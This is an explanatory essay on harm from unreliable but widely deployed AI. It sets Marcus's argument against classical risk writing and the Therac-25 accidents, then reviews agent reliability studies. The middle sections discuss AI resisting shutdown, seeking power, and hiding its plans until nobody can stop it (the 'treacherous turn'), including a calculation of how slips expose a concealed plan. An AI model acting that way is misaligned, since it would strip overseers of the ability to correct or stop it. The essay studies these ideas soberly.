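# Harm from AI that is unreliable but widely deployed

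## What does it mean to say that AI can be dangerous without being reliable?

Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, argued in his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that AI can do serious harm while it is still unreliable, if it is deployed widely enough. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match or surpass people at almost all mental work.) He called unreliable but widely deployed AI "mediocre AI", and by wide deployment he meant both the number of people who use it and its access to the outside world. Most warnings about AI have concerned machines that would outthink people, but Marcus did not expect machines to improve themselves beyond human control any time soon, and in the near term he worried about mediocre AI.

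Marcus argues that a machine need not be brilliant to cause trouble, since people of ordinary or slightly better intelligence have caused all kinds of it throughout history. He argues that the damage someone can do depends on their power, which often comes from access. His example is a single idiot with the nuclear codes, who could in principle destroy the world with modest intelligence and a great deal of undeserved access. Marcus points out that GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot, the systems of the day, both made things up, yet investors had just put $350 million into Adept, a start-up that wanted to let such systems operate any software tool in the world. Criminals had also taken an interest, and Marcus quotes a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, on fraud, impersonation and terrorist financing.

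The example of an idiot with the nuclear codes shows that a catastrophe does not require intelligence, which hardly anyone would dispute. But it assumes that the idiot already has the codes, and governments go to some lengths to keep such people from getting them. Whether anyone would give an unreliable machine comparable access depends on institutions, and Marcus said only that the probability of the worst outcomes was not zero. Still, the example usefully draws attention to access. If access matters that much, the danger depends only partly on how clever a system is, and much of the rest depends on what people decide to connect it to.

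### The basic terms

Marcus had language models in mind. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a vast quantity of text and uses them to write, translate, summarise or answer questions. It produces likely text, which is often true, but nothing in the process guarantees that. When a model presents a falsehood as fact, people call this a hallucination. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists some recorded cases, including a made-up precedent in a legal brief and a made-up discount fare for bereaved passengers.

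On its own, a model only produces text. Developers can connect it to tools, which are other software it can operate, such as a calculator, a web search, an email account or a payment system. A model that takes actions through tools is an agent. Its permissions are the data and accounts it can use and the actions it can take without further approval. Bengio and colleagues divide this idea into "access", the channels and resources open to a system, and "permissions", its authority to do particular things, such as start a payment.

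If an online shoe shop's chatbot hallucinates a refund rule, a customer gets a wrong answer and may well notice. If the shop gives the same model a tool for issuing refunds, the same mistake pays out money. If the shop also lets it edit the order database, a mistake may delete every customer's orders. The potential harm grows because the shop has connected the model to more systems, even though the model is no less reliable than before. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents also leave people fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm.

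### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do on a good attempt, and developers usually report it as an average success rate on a test. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. Two bookkeepers, for example, might each get 95 of every 100 invoices right. Anna's mistakes always involve foreign currencies, and she notes on those invoices that she is unsure. Ben's mistakes can occur on any invoice, and he is equally confident about all his work. He may do an invoice correctly on Monday and get the same one wrong on Thursday, and he occasionally pays a supplier ten times over. Anna is more reliable than Ben, and a sensible employer would treat them differently even though their average scores are the same.

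*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result on the same task. Robustness means continuing to work when a request is reworded or equipment fails. Predictability means being able to recognise when failure is likely. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures stay limited in severity. The paper treats all four as independent of raw capability, so a highly capable system can be less reliable than a modest one working within its limits. Whether reliability improves with capability in practice has to be measured.

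NASA's teaching note *RELIABILITY* gives a numerical version of the bookkeeper example. Two manufacturers sell products that both last 100 hours on average, and a mission needs 10 hours. Product A's failure times follow an exponential distribution, so a unit that is still working is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in its first. Product B's failure times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 hours, so most units fail near the average. About one in ten of A's units will fail during the mission, compared with roughly one in eighty of B's.

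### An accounting of harm

A simple formula ties these ideas together:

expected harm = number of actions × chance of a harmful error × chance that nobody catches it × severity

"Expected" here means the statistical average over many repetitions, and severity is the average damage from an error that isn't caught. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score by multiplying probability by severity, a method they trace to a 1981 formulation by Kaplan and Garrick. The number of actions and the chance of catching an error should be separate terms in the formula because they depend largely on the people who deploy a model, and a test of the model alone leaves them out.

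Suppose that the shoe shop's agent improves from one year to the next and the shop sends it more work.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds handled | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with a harmful error | 4% | 2% |
| Share of errors that nobody catches | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss per uncaught error | $50 | $50 |
| Expected loss | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The loss grew fivefold even though the error rate halved, because the shop sent the agent ten times as much work. With the other factors fixed, total harm rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. The factors can also affect one another. The shop gave the agent more work because it had improved, and Bengio and colleagues describe the same pattern across the industry, where companies have deployed far more AI systems because the systems have generally become more reliable. Staff also have less reason to check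 the work of an agent that rarely makes mistakes. If they now miss 80% of its errors, the second year's loss comes to $8,000.

Even so, the second year was not necessarily worse overall. In the table, each customer faces half the risk of the year before, and the clerks who used to handle the other 9,000 refunds presumably made mistakes too. We would also need to know the clerks' error rate to judge whether the agent did net harm.

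Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above some search results, show how a small error rate can produce many wrong answers when a system is widely used. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of 4,326 searches that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. The answers were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and the Times estimated that this meant tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, in a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*.

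That figure is too high, because it assumes that every search produces an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit from March and April 2026, found overviews for only 13.7% of its queries. If that share held for all searches, the hourly count would drop to roughly seven million. The count is probably lower still, because Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, which OpenAI built from questions that at least one AI model had failed. Google objected that the set contains errors and does not resemble what people search for.

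Seven million an hour would still be a lot of errors, but harm depends on severity too. One of the wrong answers gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986. Nor do the figures show a rising total. With the error rate down from 15% to 9%, wrong answers would have become more numerous only if Google had been showing at least two-thirds more overviews by February. Counts of incidents with agents call for the same caution. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, passes on a finding by the news site Axios, and concedes that most of those incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. (He goes on to ask about the others, which is fair.)

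A worse defect of averages is that they hide rare, severe failures. One refund agent might make a $10 mistake once in every 100 refunds, and another a $100,000 mistake once in a million. The expected loss is ten cents a refund for both. A trial of 1,000 refunds would turn up about ten of the small mistakes but would have a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing the large one, so the agent that could bankrupt the shop would almost certainly get a perfect score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can look fine in an average. Aviation aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and no test of a few hundred tasks could confirm a rate anywhere near that low.

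How rare errors need to be depends heavily on whether a person checks the AI's work. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan are less strict about tools such as coding assistants, because a person reviews what they produce. For unattended work with high stakes, they judge that accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before one could stop worrying about what the remaining failures look like.

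### Three routes to harm, and the state of AI in late 2026

Unreliable AI can cause harm in three ways. An error-prone agent with broad permissions can make a single mistake that does damage before anyone stops it. A small mistake can become the input to further automated steps, which spread it and add new mistakes. And a person who intends harm can do more with flawed help from AI than with no help.

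Misuse fits this account least well. When the refund agent malfunctions, its unreliability causes the harm, whereas a fraudster profits from what a model does well and is hindered by its errors. Marcus put malfunction and misuse under one heading in 2023, but they share only that neither requires an excellent machine. Marcus (2026) repeated the point that October in *Breaking news*, remarking in a discussion of a Latin American hacking group that such attackers do not need state-of-the-art systems.

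The word "mediocre" is less accurate now, since by late 2026 some models exceed experts in some fields. The argument no longer describes AI in general, if it ever did, but it still applies to systems and tasks where errors persist. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, call AI's abilities "jagged" because systems that could answer expert-level science questions still struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long job. Newer models may have overcome any one of these failures.

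People also often don't use the best model. When Oumi tested AI Overviews, a feature with more than two billion users, Google was probably running a cheaper and less capable version of Gemini 3, according to The Decoder. A company answering questions on that scale has good reason to cut costs. *Slopworld 2035*, a piece of fiction about the dangers of mediocre AI, describes where this could lead. A software company finds its AI agents too unreliable to design buildings and uses a hard-coded program instead. The residents of one block end up with black mould, huge air-conditioning bills and no wheelchair access.

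Marcus no longer bases his argument on AI being mediocre. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) urged the US government to withdraw current agents until their makers can fix them, as it would a car with defective brakes. He was responding to incidents involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. He objected that nobody can trust the technology, a problem that applies to highly capable systems as much as to poor ones.

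## What did the classical arguments assume about competence?

Before Marcus, most people who warned of catastrophe from AI worried about machines that would work too well. The classical argument holds that a highly competent AI with a wrong goal would pursue it effectively against human interests. Stephen Hawking gave the best-known short version in October 2015, when he wrote in answer to questions on Reddit that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchange, in which Hawking compares humanity to ants in a valley that a hydroelectric project will flood, even though the head of the project may have nothing against ants.

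Hawking was replying to a teacher of AI who held nearly the opposite view. The teacher told students that AI is dangerous in the way any complicated, half-understood program is, because it may do something unexpected in an unusual case. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent warnings like his as a fear of evil machines, but he did not comment on unpredictable code. His view and the teacher's rest on different assumptions about how well the machine works.

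### The argument in its own texts

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. Suppose a machine plans well and its only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win. If a programmer changed its goal to winning at draughts, it would win less chess, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. Nobody needs to build in a survival instinct, because self-protection and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal. Later writers call this instrumental convergence.

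Omohundro derived these drives from how a nearly rational system would act, one that weighs possible outcomes by their value and likelihood and picks the best action. The further a real system falls short of that, the less we can predict about it from his derivation.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, defined the AI to fear partly by its competence. He described an "optimization process", a system that hits small targets in large search spaces. His example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. Yudkowsky also warned against inferring what an AI would do from what it could do. He called this the fallacy of the giant cheesecake, after the idea that superintelligent machines must produce enormous cheesecakes because they would be able to.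 The argument therefore needs a premise about goals as well as ability.

According to the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky argued to him that intelligence can serve any goal and that an AI does not have to hate you to hurt you. Caplan agreed at least that AIs are not automatically nice.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he described a "treacherous turn". A system with a bad goal does best by behaving well while it is weak, because people would correct it if it misbehaved. It acts on its real goal only when they can no longer stop it. If that is right, a clean record in testing is weak evidence of how a very capable system will behave later.

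The most explicit version is a report by another philosopher. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as given:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use it.
3. Safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use.
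4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do a great deal of damage, say more than a trillion dollars in all.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith first put the chance of all six at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

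He also states how competent the AI has to be. It must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, science or persuasion. It must make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model must be good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, makes plans but fails the last condition because its model covers only the Go board. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the conditions in terms that researchers can check more easily, such as whether a system is aware that it is an AI and aware of whether it is in training or in use.

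None of Carlsmith's conditions requires a system to be reliable. It has to excel at some tasks, but he says explicitly that it need not plan in every circumstance or keep the same objectives throughout. A program that was excellent at breaking into computers but very bad at processing invoices could qualify. Humans are also fairly error-prone, and they still gained power over chimpanzees. A silly mistake by a model is therefore not enough to refute the classical argument, because whether mistakes matter depends on which steps they would disrupt.

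### Which steps survive mistakes

| Claim in the classical argument | If the system often makes mistakes |
|---|---|
| Its goal differs from what people intended | Survives |
| It seeks resources and resists shutdown | Survives in part, since it may try and fail |
| It keeps its goal as it changes itself | Fails unless it can check its own changes |
| It hides its plans until nobody can stop it | Fails for long plans, but perhaps not for short ones |
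| It outwits people who resist | Mostly fails |
| People rely on it, and it acts faster than they do | Survives |

The claim about wrong goals assumes very little competence from the AI. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he warns may be apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It classified every photograph in their final test correctly, but did no better than chance when the army tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

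*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by the AI researchers Brauner and Chan, describes a better-documented case, in which a health-care system meant to allocate care by need used past spending as a stand-in for need. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the system underestimated how ill they were. The error was systematic, so the system harmed more people as it assessed more patients, without any need for planning or cunning.

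Keeping a goal takes far more competence. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrites its own code many times and would need some way to avoid corrupting its goal by accident. If each rewrite left the goal intact 99.9% of the time, the goal would have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. He suggested that such a system might use formal proof, in which a simple program checks every step, because a checked proof of ten billion steps is as trustworthy as one of ten steps. Bostrom's schemer is so alarming because it works steadily towards one end for years. A sloppier system could still do harm, but its goal would drift too much for it to do that.

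Errors hurt concealment even more, since one slip can give the plan away. Suppose a secret plan takes 1,000 actions and each carries a 1% chance of a slip that exposes it. The chance of getting through unnoticed is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. To have a 90% chance, the system would have to slip no more than about once in 9,500 actions. But a plan of ten actions would stay hidden about nine times in ten even at the 1% rate. The calculation also overstates the chance of detection, because it treats slips as independent and assumes that somebody understands what each one means. Carlsmith expects systems to make fewer mistakes of this kind as they get better at foreseeing the consequences of their actions, though he adds that people may also get better at catching them.

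The classical writers and Marcus disagree directly about whether an AI must outwit resistance to be dangerous. Marcus's example is an idiot with the nuclear codes, who is dangerous because somebody handed them over. Yudkowsky would object that such power came from intelligence in the first place. He wrote that people who say intelligence is no match for a gun talk as if guns had grown on trees. On his scale, which runs from amoeba to human, the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny, so Marcus's idiot is already very capable.

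I think both can be right, because they are about different systems. A sufficiently competent system could obtain access that nobody meant to give it. A poor one has only the access people grant it, so those people decide how much damage it can do, and they can also revoke the access.

That leaves dependence and speed, neither of which requires a machine to be right. Carlsmith notes, following Bostrom, that a modern chip cycles roughly ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. A machine can make bad decisions as quickly as good ones. Such worries go back at least to 1960.

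### Machines that people trusted

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, argued that people could lose effective control of a machine that remained, in theory, open to their criticism, because it might act too quickly for the criticism to matter. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in machines, imagined a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation.

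Wiener anticipated the classical argument too, since his war machine pursues a wrong goal well. But he also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns. The broom can only carry water, and it has no strategy or wish to deceive anyone. The apprentice is in trouble because he started it without knowing how to stop it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow supplied a theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents should be expected in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, which means that each event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Several small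 faults, each harmless alone, can then combine into a disaster. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices do not always help, because they add parts that can interact.

The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Several died from their injuries.

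The machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, and other equipment evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent electrical safeguards prevented this. AECL left most of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

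The first patient, in Georgia, told the operator that the machine had burned her, but staff did not believe it could have. In July 1985, at a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine kept stopping and indicating that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed each time, as operators often did, because the machine constantly stopped for minor faults. AECL could not reproduce the problem, but its engineers suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. They changed the design and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer.

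AECL modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, that September. In December a woman treated there developed red stripes on her hip. When the hospital asked, AECL replied that its machine could not have caused them.

In March 1986 an experienced radiation therapy operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected it within a few seconds, but the machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program missed any correction made during that time. The screen showed an electron treatment and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated an underdose, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the beam hit him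 again. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads. Later estimates put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the treatment.

AECL's engineers spent a day on the machine, failed to reproduce the fault and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital resumed treatments, and four days later the same thing happened to another patient, who died within weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, repeating her keystrokes until the message came back. The fault appeared only when someone typed quickly, as the operator had learned to do with practice. AECL's testers had typed too slowly to trigger it.

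The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different bug. The program skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could start the beam with the turntable in the wrong place. AECL eventually added independent hardware to cut the beam off.

The Therac-20's software contained the same editing fault, but on that machine it blew fuses and annoyed the staff. The fault became deadly only when AECL built the Therac-25 without the hardware interlocks that had protected patients from software errors.

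By ordinary standards, the Therac-25 worked well. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a summary of the lessons, lists "Confusing Reliability with Safety" among the causes, because the machine had worked correctly tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone. People would have trusted it less if it had failed more often. But it did terribly if reliability also covers how bad the failures are. AECL's first safety analysis had left out the software.

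These were not typical software accidents either. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, where the designers overlooked some condition and the program did what they had asked. So safety engineers were already familiar with one of the classical premises, that a machine could faithfully carry out a wrong instruction. The classical writers added the idea that the machine would resist correction.

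### The reply from the classical side

Carlsmith bases his case for worrying about power-seeking on this difference. He calls the damage from a crashed plane or a melted reactor passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to stay or spread. He grants that a system that does not seek power can do a lot of harm, but says it can do so only with the power it already has and won't resist being switched off. He finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice and contain such a problem before it threatened their existence. Weaker systems are also more likely to misbehave where people can see them, which gives early warning, whereas a competent adversary would give less warning as it improved.

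This is a strong reply, and the Therac-25 partly supports it. There were eleven machines and six overdoses, and the machine never hid anything from Hager. But correction took more than a year and a half, even with injured patients as evidence. The fault appeared only under rare conditions, and the manufacturer resisted correction even though the machine did not, repeatedly assuring hospitals that overdoses could not happen. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents.

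Carlsmith also allows for cases between a wrecked plane and a scheming AI, such as an escaped virus, which has no intelligence but spreads and becomes harder to contain. How reassuring his reply is depends heavily on whether AI errors could spread in a similar way and whether people would stop them in time.

He also argues that few people will use a system that plainly misbehaves. If designers cannot stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, he expects that nobody will buy the robots, so few cats will die. He adds that failure is expensive, citing the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company about $20 billion directly. That example shows how strong the incentive to avoid failure is, but Boeing incurred those costs only after two crashes had killed everyone on board.

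A product can be unreliable and still worth buying. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, expects companies to replace employees with AI even where the employees would do the job better, because the AI costs less and never tires. Carlini, a security researcher, adds that people often admit when a job is beyond them, whereas the models of early 2025 would keep going anyway. He thinks it entirely plausible that a billion dollars of harm could be spread thinly over a few hundred million people, though he does not expect one failure to cost billions.

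Such losses count against AI only if they exceed what would have happened without it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes two ways they could. AI might make more mistakes than people but still be cheap enough to take over the work, or it might make fewer mistakes but be central to systems so interconnected that one failure brings down the whole system. The second is Perrow's worry, and a falling error rate would not remove it. Such failures may already be harder to contain than they were in 1985. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

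Some researchers think the quarrel between the two camps is a mistake. Brauner and Chan, who helped organise a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, trace present harms and possible extinction to the same causes: developers do not know how to make AI behave reliably as intended, competition pushes companies to release it early, and hardly anyone holds them to account. They cite Microsoft's rushed release of its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authority, whose AI-based risk profiles led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud. Carlini likewise puts today's harms and human extinction on a single spectrum, with more capable models at the far end.

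They are surely right about haste and accountability, since a company that skips its safety tests will miss both kinds of fault. The shared technical cause is less convincing. An agent that can finish a long job without slipping up causes fewer accidents, but if its goal were bad it would also be better at keeping a plan secret. Work on reliability alone could therefore reduce one danger and increase the other. (Brauner and Chan accept that the work on the two problems sometimes differs.)

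Limits on access are a better candidate for a common remedy. Carlsmith compares them to hiring a contractor, Bob. You pay Bob for his work, but you don't give him access to the company bank account. That protects you whether Bob is careless or dishonest, unless he is very good at hacking.

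## How unreliable are current systems, and does greater capability fix it?

How strictly an AI agent's access to something like a bank account needs to be limited depends partly on how unreliable the agent is. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have tried to measure this. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The Princeton group tested the models on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that most people could answer with some patience, but that may involve searching the web, opening a spreadsheet and doing a sum. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent handles customer service. It talks to a simulated passenger and changes bookings or pays refunds in a simulated database, and it passes only if the database ends up exactly as it should. This part has 50 tasks, but the group used only 26 because another team had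 found mistakes in the other 24.

Each model attempted every task five times. Where developers allowed it, the researchers switched off the randomness in how a model chooses its words, so that any remaining variation came from other sources, such as rounding errors and server load. To test the agents under worse conditions, they had a model reword each request in five ways, including typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also injected faults, such as timeouts, into a fifth of the agents' tool calls, renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they used another model, GPT-4o, to check the records for broken rules.

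From all this they calculated twelve measures.

| Part of reliability | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Consistency | Same kinds of action | Fairly high |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | Much lower |
| Consistency | Same cost in time and computing | Varied widely, above all on GAIA |
| Robustness | Accuracy despite tool failures | Close to the maximum for most models |
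| Robustness | Accuracy despite changed data formats | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Robustness | Accuracy despite reworded requests | Differed greatly between models |
| Predictability | Calibration | Better in recent models |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |
| Predictability | Brier score, which combines the previous two | Better on τ-bench |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule | Much better in the newest models |
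| Safety | Severity of the broken rules | Mostly low to moderate |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months the study covers. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistency is easier on τ-bench because the agent chooses from a short list of possible actions, whereas on GAIA it can visit any page on the web.

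The fall in broken rules is good news because rule-breaking bears most directly on harm. When agents did break a rule on τ-bench, they most often charged or refunded an incorrect amount. Oddly, most models performed well when a tool crashed, but some did noticeably worse when a user worded the same request differently. An agent can retry a failed search, but if it misreads a request on GAIA, it may start an entirely different search and never return to the right one.

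Calibration and discrimination measure different things about an agent's confidence. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, for example, about 70% of the tasks to which it gives 70% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that gives every task 70% and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a manager decide which jobs to check. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, have become better calibrated, but on GAIA they have not become better at picking out their own failures, and some of the newest are worse. Discrimination did improve on τ-bench, but most models' confidence was still no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

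### How the consistency score works

An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 minus the ratio of the variance in its pass-or-fail results to the maximum possible variance. If p is the agent's chance of success, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, so the score simplifies to (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails the task, and 0 if it passes half the time. The agent's overall consistency score is the average across all tasks.

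Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different scores. A steady agent, like Anna the bookkeeper, always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. An erratic agent, like Ben, has an 80% chance of succeeding on every task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency score | 1 | (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| Tasks it passes at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
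| Tasks it passes in all five runs | 80% | 0.8⁵ = 33% |

The erratic agent looks better than the steady one if one success in five tries is enough, and far worse if every try has to succeed. The steady agent's errors are systematic, so an employer could give it the jobs it can do and send the others to a clerk. That isn't possible with the erratic agent, because its errors are inconsistent and it has no such list of safe jobs.

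An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If an agent's chance of success on each task rises from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to 0, even though it has improved. So agents could be completing more tasks every time even if their consistency score stays flat. This scoring may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. But they also note that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they kept getting them wrong.

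Testing each task only five times has the opposite effect, because an erratic agent can look consistent by chance over so few runs. With five runs, the erratic agent in the table would score about 0.49 on average instead of its true 0.36. The models were probably somewhat less consistent than their scores suggest.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

The study includes none of the models that lead the field in late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a simpler test from Google, covers them. It has 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

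The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on every try and every question variant in a family, the five models' average fell to 85.8%. The best scored 92.4%, and Faisal (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions, but not consistently. Across all 18 models, which included cheaper and faster ones, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

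Much of the drop among the leading models follows from their single-try error rates rather than from a hidden defect those scores missed. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Even a 3% error rate therefore matters to anyone who needs several right answers in a row, and a long automated job may need hundreds.

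The exam is also harsh by design. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a wrong answer would look absurd. The five models predate the current leaders, so this filter was less unfair to the newest models than to the old ones. People would presumably make mistakes too if they had to count mugs in many pictures. Questions about what a picture shows accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with these than with text. The exam therefore probably exaggerates the problem for an agent that only reads and writes text. But each question needs only one answer and no tools, so the exam leaves out most of the ways an agent can go wrong.

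### What a 50% time horizon leaves out

The best-known measure of AI progress is harder to reconcile with all this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. By February 2026, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about fourteen and a half hours. This does not necessarily mean that someone could leave the agent alone with nearly two days' work.

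METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it, though an AI agent often finishes much sooner. METR pays people to do most of the tasks and times them, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon fails about half of the ten-hour tasks it attempts.

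An agent with a 50% success rate may also be steady, getting the same result each time it repeats a task, or erratic. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a model from 2025 with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its results were steadier than coin tosses, with a consistency score of at least 0.67 on those tasks, but a user would still have to find out which third a new task belonged to.

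METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5 it was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. For Opus 4.6 it was 63 minutes, about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon.

Even an 80% success rate is a low standard, since one attempt in five fails. Bengio and colleagues were probably relying on figures of this kind when they wrote in early 2026 that agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve through its 50% and 80% points gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This estimate is unreliable because it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, but it gives some idea of the gap between succeeding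 half the time and hardly ever failing.

Estimates of long horizons are uncertain. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in March, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR, which had just corrected a mistake in its calculations. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time hardly changed, so the estimated rate of progress is more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves.

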